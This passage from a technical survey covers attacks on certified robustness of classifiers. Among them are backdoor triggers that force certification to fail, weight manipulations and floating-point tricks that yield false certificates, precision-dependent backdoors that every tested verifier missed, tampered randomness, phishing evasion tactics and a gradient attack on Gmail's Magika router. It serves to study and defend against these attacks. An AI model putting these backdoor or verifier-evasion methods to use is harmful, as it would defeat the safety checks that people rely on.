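With ε = 0.5 and R = 0.8, moving the input by slightly more than 0.3 is enough to get it rejected. If R is above 2ε, the input still passes a perfect check after any move of ε, but a certifier that sometimes misses safe inputs may reject it.

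Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, demonstrated such attacks on the leading certified defences of the time. They call every defence based on this check inherently over-cautious, whether or not its certifier is complete. Mangal and colleagues, who argue for certification at the point of use, acknowledge the problem in a footnote.

Published certified accuracy gives a rough idea of how many inputs are at risk. Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet figure drops by 10 points between a radius of 0.5 and one of 1.0. If one model produced both results, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could turn correct answers into rejections on at most 10 per cent of images in a system that checks at 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the drop is 16 points. Publishing the radius of each input would help this attacker choose targets, since an input with a radius just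 above ε may need only a tiny perturbation to be rejected.

### Backdoors that cause abstention

An attacker who can influence training can make certification fail even for inputs that were not originally close to a decision boundary. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes a hidden trigger, a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image, that makes certification fail whenever it appears. In one version, the attacker trains the model and sells it to the victim. The attacker adds a term to the training loss that rewards overlap between the certifier's bounds for different classes on images with the trigger. In the other version, the victim trains the model, and the attacker adds 1 per cent extra training images with the trigger and random labels. The model cannot learn a stable answer for these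 images, so the gaps between its class scores are too small to certify.

The next table gives the share of triggered MNIST digits that received a certificate, for networks trained with a certified method. The radii are ℓ∞ distances on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

| Radius | No attack | 1% poisoned data | Attacker trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.2% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% | 14.6% |
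| 0.03 | 96.5% | 45.9% | 17.0% |
| 0.04 | 95.7% | 84.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 20.5% |

On digits without the trigger, both attacks changed the certified share by less than half a percentage point, so a developer who certified an ordinary test set would not notice either attack. Lorenz and colleagues also tested German traffic signs, and they report losses of up to 95 points across their experiments.

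Poisoning hardly reduced the certified share at a radius of 0.05, so the attacker failed to make the system abstain. But the poisoned networks' average accuracy on triggered digits was 8.8 per cent, so many of the certificates at that radius, and probably most, were for wrong answers.

What an abstention costs depends on the fallback. If a simpler model takes over, accuracy falls in proportion to the abstention rate a:

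total accuracy = (1 − a) × model accuracy + a × fallback accuracy.

In a made-up example where the model is 95 per cent accurate and the fallback is 70 per cent accurate, raising a, the share of inputs rejected, from 5 to 95 per cent lowers total accuracy from about 94 to 71 per cent. If people review the rejected inputs instead, the work grows. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input, so the same increase in a would multiply the total classification time by almost 19.

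An attacker could exploit systems that hand decisions to a human when certification fails. A sticker on a traffic sign could make a self-driving car return control to its driver at that sign. If an app store sends uncertified apps to human reviewers, an attacker could flood them and delay legitimate updates by hiding a trigger that makes certification fail in a widely used software library.

### Proposed remedies

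The most direct protection against small pushes is to train models whose inputs have radii of at least 2ε. However, certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, and a larger radius does not stop a trigger that changes the input by more than ε. Lorenz and colleagues found that existing backdoor defences, adapted to their attacks, had little or no effect.

A more precise certifier would remove the rejections that come from loose bounds. *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (Mangal and Pasareanu, 2022) proposes running fast approximate checks first and an exact one only when those are inconclusive. The exact check avoids the unnecessary rejections, but it still has to reject z in the 2ε argument, because a differently labelled input lies within ε of it. It can also be slow. According to Mangal and colleagues, leading exact methods can need five minutes per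 input to finish on up to 80 per cent of inputs, even for a small network. An attacker could overload the system by sending inputs that always reach the exact check.

Another option is to pass a rejected input to a second certified model and accept its answer if it has a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues warn in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2023) that this can make the combined system less robust. The 2ε argument shows how. Suppose the first model certifies the original image as a cat. The attacker moves the image by less than ε, to a point where the first model still answers "cat" but can't certify it. The system then uses the second model, which may certify the altered image as a dog. Both certificates are true of the models that issued them, but the system's answer has changed within the distance ε that each was supposed to cover.

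## Does the running software keep the promise made by the proof?

The theorems behind certificates concern real numbers, which can have endless digits. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which rounds them to a fixed number of leading digits. Neural networks often run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. This format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next one it can store is 16,777,218. A program that starts from 16,777,216, adds 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216 therefore gets 0 in single precision. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it gets 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, since subtracting first gives 1 in either format.

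Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two ways. The certifier may round its calculation and report a radius that is too large, or the deployed network may round its scores and give an answer that the exact network in the proof would not give. Programming mistakes and bad random numbers can also make certificates false. Anyone who can send inputs to a model may be able to exploit some of these faults, but exploiting most of them requires a dishonest supplier of the model or software.

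### Adversarial examples just inside the radius

For a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b, the exact certified radius is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that a computer may report a slightly larger radius. The paper's attack moves the input towards the decision boundary by the reported radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the label while staying within that radius of the original input. The attacker needs the model's weights, but the attack works on unmodified models and ordinary test images.

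The researchers trained 45 linear classifiers, each to tell two MNIST digits apart. When a standard library measured the size of the change, the attack's success rate reached 23 per cent on one classifier, but much of this came from rounding in the measurement. When the researchers required the true size to be within the radius, the highest success rate was 0.16 per cent. They also tested two verifiers for neural networks, using the library's measurements. β-CROWN, a bound propagation program, approved 53 of 2,078 images at a radius where the researchers already had an adversarial example. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming, a kind of exhaustive search, approved 1,531 of 9,671 for an ordinarily trained network.

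Errors of this kind usually make little practical difference. In one example, the radius was wrong in the 13th decimal place, which is too small an error to help an attacker. But subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error grows with the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier whose radius of about 3 × 10¹⁶ was wrong by about 1,000. To avoid such errors, they compute the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the limits outwards at each step, and they report the lower limit. On random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate from about 50 per cent to zero.

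### Three faults in a Lipschitz certifier

Lipschitz certifiers rely on a limit to how fast the network's scores can change with the input. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three faults in a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released in 2021.

The certifier finds the largest factor by which each layer's weights can lengthen a vector, and multiplies these factors together. To estimate the factor for each layer except the last, it starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the weights and their transpose, which turns it towards the direction that the weights stretch most. After each round, it divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers manageable, first adding 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This addition is harmless unless the weights are so small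 that the length is below that number, in which case the rescaled vector is too short and the estimated factor is too small.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST classifier that had 98.45 per cent accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel out, so the network's answers and true sensitivity stayed almost the same. But the certifier underestimated the factor for the shrunken layer, which made its estimate of the network's overall sensitivity too low. It reported 98.42 per cent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images. Since the test set has 10,000 images, the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2 per cent. Anyone who publishes a model online could use this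 trick to make it look robust.

The second fault is that the certifier, which should compare the winning class with every other class, skipped any class whose score equalled the winner's. If every score is the same, it has nothing to compare and certifies the answer at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can exploit this without controlling the model. Tobler and colleagues used a gradient search to find inputs that made every score zero on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. These inputs did not have to resemble real pictures, so an attacker gets a false certificate but not necessarily a convincing image.

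The third fault comes from rounding alone. When the weights are around 10⁻³⁸, near the bottom of the range that single precision can store accurately, the certifier rounds the Lipschitz constant to zero and approves every answer at every radius. An attacker would have to supply the weights to exploit this.

### A formally verified replacement

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and approaches each layer's factor from above, so stopping early can only make the certificate more cautious. The proof guarantees that if the program certifies an answer at ε, no input within ε of the original would get a different answer. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

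Computing the Lipschitz constants took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. This is done once per model, after which each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, the verified robust accuracy was 35.95 per cent, only 0.22 percentage points below the 2021 certifier's figure. The new certifier's main limitation is that it handles only simple networks with fully connected layers and no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its results). According to Tobler and colleagues, more advanced networks had reached 78.1 per cent at the same radius with unverified certifiers.

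The proof also assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates for all three of the networks that Tobler and colleagues had used. This happened even though a Lipschitz certifier overestimates a network's sensitivity, which might have left enough slack to absorb rounding. The false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to be of practical use to an attacker. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

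The result changed when Murray acted as a dishonest supplier and altered the networks. Murray added a million to every value in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the certificates unchanged. In single precision, representable numbers near a million are a sixteenth apart, so the network loses detail that the cancellation cannot restore. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of the certified CIFAR-10 images. The search can miss examples, so the true numbers may be higher.

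Murray fixes this by subtracting an allowance for rounding. The system certifies an answer only if, for every rival class,

gap − Lε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0.

The gap is the difference between the winning score and the rival's score, and L is the Lipschitz constant for that difference in exact arithmetic. E₀ bounds the rounding error at the input received, and E₁ bounds it at any input within ε. A larger L could not replace E₀ and E₁, because rounding can make a score jump between two inputs however close they are. The new check rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. The table shows how much the check lowers verified robust accuracy. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

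| Data | Radius | No allowance for rounding | With allowance | With allowance and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because its inputs contain many values and the radius is small. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, so they take up more of the gap when the radius is small relative to that size. On three other models, the allowance caused losses of 0.8 to 3.6 points.

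Murray's method also computes the CIFAR-10 network's constants in about 20 seconds instead of 19 hours. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but wrote the certifier in Python. The certifier could therefore contain programming mistakes like those in the 2021 certifier. The Dafny proof rules out mistakes of this kind.

### Networks that detect where they are running

A dishonest supplier can also build a network that misbehaves only on particular computers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantee holds for the exact network, and practically sound if it holds for whatever the deployed network computes.

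In one experiment, researchers took an MNIST network and added units that ignore the picture and add up fixed numbers. One unit calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, and the result differs between single and double precision. Other units add long lists of numbers whose total depends on the order of addition, which varies with the software, the processor and the number of images processed at once. These results can switch on a backdoor that changes nearly all the network's answers. One version was 98.11 per cent accurate in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision.

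The researchers tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images. They ran the tests of addition order in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes.

| Trigger | Where the backdoor switched on | Verifiers that missed it |
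|---|---|---|
| Precision | In the chosen precision | All eight |
| Order, easiest to verify | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest | None of the 8 | All eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the other four verifiers' success on the harder trigger to luck, because nothing in the verifiers' design guarantees it. The hardest trigger never switched on, but some valid order of addition would switch it on. The precision trigger exposed the more serious failure, because it worked as designed and every verifier missed it.

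Szász and colleagues offer no fix, but they expect that a practically sound verifier would have to know the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every addition, and that the deployed system would have to follow them exactly. Murray's allowance may avoid part of this requirement, because the underlying error bound holds for any order of addition in a stated precision. But the Rocq proof covers only one order and leaves out hardware that merges several operations into one, and Murray did not test the method on these networks.

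### Noise that does not match the proof

The proof behind randomized smoothing depends on the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlapping. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that rounding can destroy this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value of 210/255, the rounded result still carries information about the original value. Subtracting 210/255 from that result and adding it back returned exactly the same number in practically every trial. Noisy copies of 0 passed the same test only 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that answers 1 when a number passes and 0 when it fails therefore has a smoothed answer of 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed answer is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

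Voráček and Hein applied the same test to every pixel of an image. They built a two-class classifier with 100 per cent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine this classifier with a normal network and use it only for inputs near a known test set, much as some car makers' software recognized emissions tests. On the ordinary classifiers they tried, the usual certificates hardly differed from sound ones.

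Their fix rounds each noisy image to whole brightness steps and draws the rounded values directly from random integers, with probabilities computed precisely in advance. Certified accuracy stayed almost the same. When the program reused the same noise for every image, certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.82 for the usual method. With fresh noise it took 31.70 seconds, and an ImageNet image with 10,000 copies took 129 seconds instead of 8.65. Reusing noise is fine for a test set, but a deployed system should probably draw fresh noise, because the usual threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't know it.

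Even the integer method needs fair random bits. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the random number generator in NumPy, a standard Python library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. Their most effective attack flipped one bit in some of the 64-bit numbers to make negative noise positive. The strongest version, which made all the noise positive, enlarged 28 per cent of the radii they compared by more than half, and one grew 81-fold. That radius must have started at 0.01 or less, because no radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25. A milder version enlarged 9 per cent of the radii by more than half. Neither version changed accuracy enough for a user to notice.

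The US standards agency NIST publishes 15 tests for random number generators. Three of them caught every version of the attack on sequences of a million bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for those three, but the mildest attacks usually passed until sequences exceeded about 100,000 bits. A separate test, which checked whether 5,000 noise values followed a normal distribution, missed one attack. Dahiya and colleagues call for standards that use larger samples and test the noise distributions used in machine learning. The NIST suite takes hours to run, so operators can't use it to check noise continuously.

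### What the attacker needs and what the fixes cost

| Fault | What the attacker needs | Fix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded radius | Knowledge of the weights | Interval arithmetic | Not measured |
| Tied scores | Knowledge of the weights | Correct the comparison | Negligible |
| Underestimated Lipschitz constant | Control of the weights | Compute an upper limit and track rounding | 20 seconds to 19 hours per model on CIFAR-10 |
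| Rounded network scores, at standard radii | Control of the weights | Subtract a rounding allowance | 0.2 to 19 points of verified robust accuracy |
| Backdoor tied to the computer | Control of the weights and knowledge of the deployment | None demonstrated | |
| Rounded smoothing noise | Control of the classifier | Draw noise from integers | Up to 15 times the computation on ImageNet |
| Tampered random numbers | Control of a library, cloud service or chip | Test large samples | Hours per test run |

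Defenders who train their own models and trust their software need to worry mainly about rounded radii and tied scores, and only tied scores are likely to matter in practice. Defenders who download a model can run a repaired certifier on its weights, which would expose the halving and doubling trick but not a backdoor tied to precision or addition order. The backdoors that Szász and colleagues built change nearly every answer, so defenders could catch them by measuring accuracy on the machine, precision and batch size they will use. A backdoor that changed only a few answers could escape this test.

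## What do attackers of malware, phishing and intrusion detectors do?

Even a sound certificate from correct software covers only the changes its designers considered. In image experiments, researchers choose those changes. Malware, phishing and intrusion detectors face attackers who profit from evading them and can use whatever method is easiest. The published evidence suggests that the easiest method is rarely a small, carefully computed change.

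### What an attacker may alter

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, even if it doesn't resemble an input that the model gets right. The paper classifies attacks by whether the attacker can choose the starting input, and by what the finished input must still look like or do.

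| Type of attack | Starting input | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Given | People must not notice any change | The case that norm limits imitate |
| Content-preserving change | Given | The content must survive | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It must seem real to a person | An advertisement that secretly gives a command to a voice assistant |
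| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It must carry a certain payload | Malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | A voice command played when nobody is listening |

In the boxing match example, a video can be altered heavily and still count as "content-preserving". The viewers want the attack to succeed, so they accept cropped pictures, wide borders or a film of somebody's television screen. People who stream matches illegally already use these tricks, all of which are very large changes in any norm.

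A norm-based certificate suits the first type of attack and covers a small part of the second. In the other three, the attacker can start from any input, so limiting the distance from the starting input hardly constrains the attack. Gilmer and colleagues place malware in the fourth type. Phishing pages fit the third, because a user has to believe them, and intrusion traffic fits the fourth, because it still has to carry out the attack.

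Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who claims a security benefit to name at least one real situation that fits the assumed rules. They concluded that most defence papers up to 2018 studied games with no link to a specific security concern. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed systems.

### How phishing pages get past a detector

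In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to check a page's logos, layout and login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages aimed at the 40 most targeted domains and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after 4,600 screenshots. The others they had looked at were just unlike the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo. The next table shows how many of the 100 pages used each tactic. The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages used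 several.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlaid forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

None of these tactics requires knowledge of the model, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades. They also change images by far more than image certificates cover. Replacing a black logo of 100 by 40 pixels with a white background changes 12,000 values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of about 110. Hedayatnia and colleagues could certify only 40 per cent of ImageNet images at the much smaller radius of 2.0.

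Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that some attackers used gradients, since only the attackers know how they made their pages. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had computed a change that made the detector confidently classify a page as legitimate, the page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tactics are common and partly successful, but weaker evidence that computed ones are absent. The researchers also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Like the sample, this search would miss most attacks that nobody noticed, because people rarely report them.

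### Why attackers choose simple methods

In a 2021 contest on evading phishing detectors, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter each page's code so that seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, while the page still looked the same in a browser. Four teams succeeded on all ten pages against all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, but the query counts did not match the teams' effort. The team with the fewest queries, 320, consisted of two people who finished on the 42nd and last day, while the team with 608 queries was one person who finished in 12 days. The team with 9,982 queries had automated them and probably did little work by hand. The winners had planned to copy the detectors with a substitute model, which takes many queries. They dropped the plan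 when they saw how few queries a rival had used, and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

A deployed classifier is also only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and most of the deep learning models that researchers attack belong to that layer. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The layers make repeated queries difficult, but a certificate for the content model covers only the last of them.

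Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial example costs an attacker less than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a telltale pattern. He also asked why a company should put adversarial examples first when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through.

Four leading security conferences published 88 papers on attacks and defences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 per cent ran tests on image data, and only 5 per cent considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

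For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked who could access each system's training data, inputs and outputs, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied types of attack. The assumptions behind all six held for some systems, but researchers often overestimated what attackers could do, particularly how many queries they could make and how much training data they could alter. Outsiders could usually either both query a model and see its outputs, or do neither.

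The survey measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and it recruited volunteers largely through social media and online communities. The proofs behind certificates hold even against an attacker with complete knowledge, so the survey's results do not undermine them. The results do suggest that a defender who uses certificates may be defending against more knowledge than most attackers have. The survey also found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than research datasets, which reduces the loss when a defender converts a certificate from ℓ2 to ℓ∞.

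### A production system where gradients worked

Gmail's malware scanning is a case where a computed attack can be worth the effort. Running the best malware detectors on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first looks for known signatures and then routes each file to a scanner for its type. One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones.

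Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, which routes files to scanners by type, rather than the scanners themselves. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the file never reaches the PDF scanner. The attack uses gradients to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries replacements for them, keeps the best and repeats. When the researchers ignored whether files would still open, changing five bytes was enough to misroute 90 per cent of them. When they changed only bytes that can vary without affecting how a file works, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive, 13 bytes were enough for 90 per cent success across seven common formats.

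With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, and it arrived. They used several simple steps besides the computed one. They picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs missed, removed its extension so that Gmail's rules would not send it to the PDF scanner, and altered it to mislead older file-type tools.

The researchers then looked for a defence against attackers who no longer have the exact model. Such attackers can train substitute models on similar data and find changes that mislead all of them, which may also mislead the real one. Retraining Magika from a different random start cut the success rate of a 10-byte attack from 90 to 35 per cent, but attackers regained most of that success by training more substitutes. Adversarial training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 per cent, and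 attacks that changed more than 10 bytes still succeeded nearly every time.

Nasr and colleagues' own defence scrambles each 16-byte block of the model's input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, using a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot predict how a changed byte will affect what the model reads. Against 512 substitute models, a 50-byte attack succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. Google put the defence into production, but it carries no guarantee. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who has the key or can make a very large number of queries could still succeed, and that even random changes cause errors once there are enough of them.

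Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the number of changed bytes measures how hard it is to attack a malware detector. A large change to a picture may reveal the attack or alter the correct label. But a program is malicious because of what it does, so changing a thousand bytes matters no more than changing ten if the program still works. In most common binary formats, an attacker can make room for over 1,000 freely chosen bytes within the first 2,048, and Magika reads only 512 bytes from that part of the file. Nasr and colleagues still use the count because it is useful for comparing defences, but they don't expect attackers to limit how many bytes they change.

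### Certifying a malware detector by edit distance

Norms do not suit program files, because inserting a single byte shifts every later byte. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead measures changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into another.

Their method is a form of randomized smoothing in which deletion replaces noise. The defender deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability p before a neural network labels the copy. Deletions alone are enough to protect against all three kinds of edit. For substitutions, the argument goes as follows:

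1. Let μ be the winner's share of the vote on the original file, and suppose the attacker substitutes r bytes.
2. A copy of the original loses all r of those bytes with probability pʳ. So at most a share 1 − pʳ of the copies contains any of them.
3. At least a share μ − (1 − pʳ) of the copies therefore has the winning label and contains none of the r bytes.
4. The altered file produces each of these copies with the same probability, so the winner's share there is at least μ − 1 + pʳ.

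Huang and colleagues show that insertions and deletions do not give the attacker a better result under this bound. With two classes and a simple majority vote, the answer cannot change as long as μ − 1 + pʳ is at least one half. The certified radius is

r = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

If p is 0.995, the radius is 119 bytes when the winning class has 95 per cent of the vote and 138 bytes when the vote is unanimous.

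The next table gives the results for MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes. Sleipnir2 and VTFeed are collections of Windows programs. The fourth column is the radius for a unanimous vote, calculated from the formula.

| Data | Deletion probability | Accuracy | Largest possible radius (bytes) | Median radius (bytes) | Median radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
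| Sleipnir2 | No smoothing | 98.9% | | | |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.009% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 | 0.23% |
| VTFeed | No smoothing | 98.9% | | | |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 0.005% |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 0.012% |

With 99.5 per cent of bytes deleted, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91 per cent at a radius of 128 bytes. Accuracy fell modestly on Sleipnir2 but much more on VTFeed, where it dropped 12 points for a median radius of 68 bytes.

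The median radius is at or just below the largest possible one in every row, so a better classifier would hardly raise it. A better proof that used only the vote shares would not help either, because the vote shares do not rule out a network that answers "benign" whenever a copy contains a byte value missing from the original file. If an attacker adds 139 bytes of that value, at a deletion probability of 99.5 per cent, at least one of them survives in slightly more than half the copies, and the answer flips.

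The defender can raise the limit only by deleting more bytes, which leaves the network fewer to classify. At the largest radius, the average number of bytes left in each copy is about 0.69 divided by the share of the file that the certificate covers, whatever the file's size. A certificate for changes to 0.056 per cent of a file leaves about 1,250 bytes per copy. Covering 1 per cent would leave about 69 bytes, and covering 10 per cent would leave about 7.

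Huang and colleagues let the system call a file malicious on a minority of the votes, because attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious. This raised the median certified radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, a radius of 582 bytes corresponds to a threshold of about 5 per cent of the vote, and lowering the threshold shrinks the radius for harmless files.

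### Repacking a program

Malware authors often change nearly the whole file. Packing tools compress or encrypt a program and add a short routine that unpacks it when it runs. Encrypting with a new key produces a different file each time. If such a tool re-encrypts a 100,000-byte section under a different key, almost every byte changes, and the edit distance between the two versions is more than 80,000. That is over 500 times the median radius of 137 bytes and over 100 times the radius of 582. Adding a 1,000-byte block of padding also exceeds both radii.

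Huang and colleagues defend edit distance by pointing out that many published attacks work in small steps, each of which edits a few more bytes, so the distance roughly tracks the attacker's effort. This is reasonable for those attacks but not for encryption or padding, where editing 10,000 bytes takes no more effort than editing 10. To show that small edits matter, they ran a set of industrial malware rules on sample files and found that in 83 per cent of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with an edit no larger than those the certificate covers. But the certificate applies to the neural network, so the rules remain just as easy to evade.

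A detector may still catch a file outside its certified radius. Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks without limiting the number of edits. Four of them produced files well beyond the certified distance, and one type of attack can make millions of edits. Even so, the smoothed detector had the lowest attack success rate of the models tested on four of the six attacks. For one attack with no known defence, smoothing lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. This evidence is experimental, so a new attack could overturn it.

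The size limit comes from measuring distance in bytes, and other guarantees avoid it. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work by Incer Romeo and colleagues, who built a classifier from hand-made yes-or-no features and constrained it so that adding selected features, however many, can never lower a file's malware score. The guarantee gives no protection if encryption hides the features that revealed the malware. Byte-deletion smoothing is also limited to detectors that read a file without running it, because a program with most of its bytes missing will not run.

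### Certifying an intrusion detector

Attackers have less freedom with network traffic, because the other end of the connection determines part of a detector's input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) accounts for this in its certificate. The detectors are two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with eight billion parameters each, which read a written description of a connection and name the type of attack, if any. Li sorts the features of a connection into three groups. Attackers directly control some, such as port numbers and the sizes of the packets they send. They influence others only through sustained behaviour, such as the overall flow rate. They cannot control the rest, such as the size of the server's replies.

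Li adds random noise only to the directly controlled features, so the certificate covers changes to those features alone. Li states that this ℓ2 certificate does not fully cover the attacker in the threat model, who has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. To cover every change this attacker can make to the controlled features of a connection, the certified ℓ2 radius must be at least ε times the square root of the number of those features. The table shows the share of test connections that the smoothed models labelled correctly and certified at that radius, for ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.25.

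| Data | Features under direct control | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

The results in the last row required training on twice as many noisy copies of each example. With standard training, the two figures were 3.0 and 3.6 per cent.

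The threat model also includes budgets of 0.15 and 0.30. A budget of 0.15 requires radii of 0.56, 0.75 and 0.78 on the three datasets. Li uses 200 noisy copies per input because each one requires a run of a language model. With that many copies, the radius at σ = 0.25 is at most about 0.46, so no input in any of the datasets is certified against the 0.15 budget. Raising σ to 1.00 gave LLaMA3-8B a median radius of 0.96 on CIC-IDS-2018, which is enough for a budget of 0.15 but less than the 1.12 needed for 0.30.

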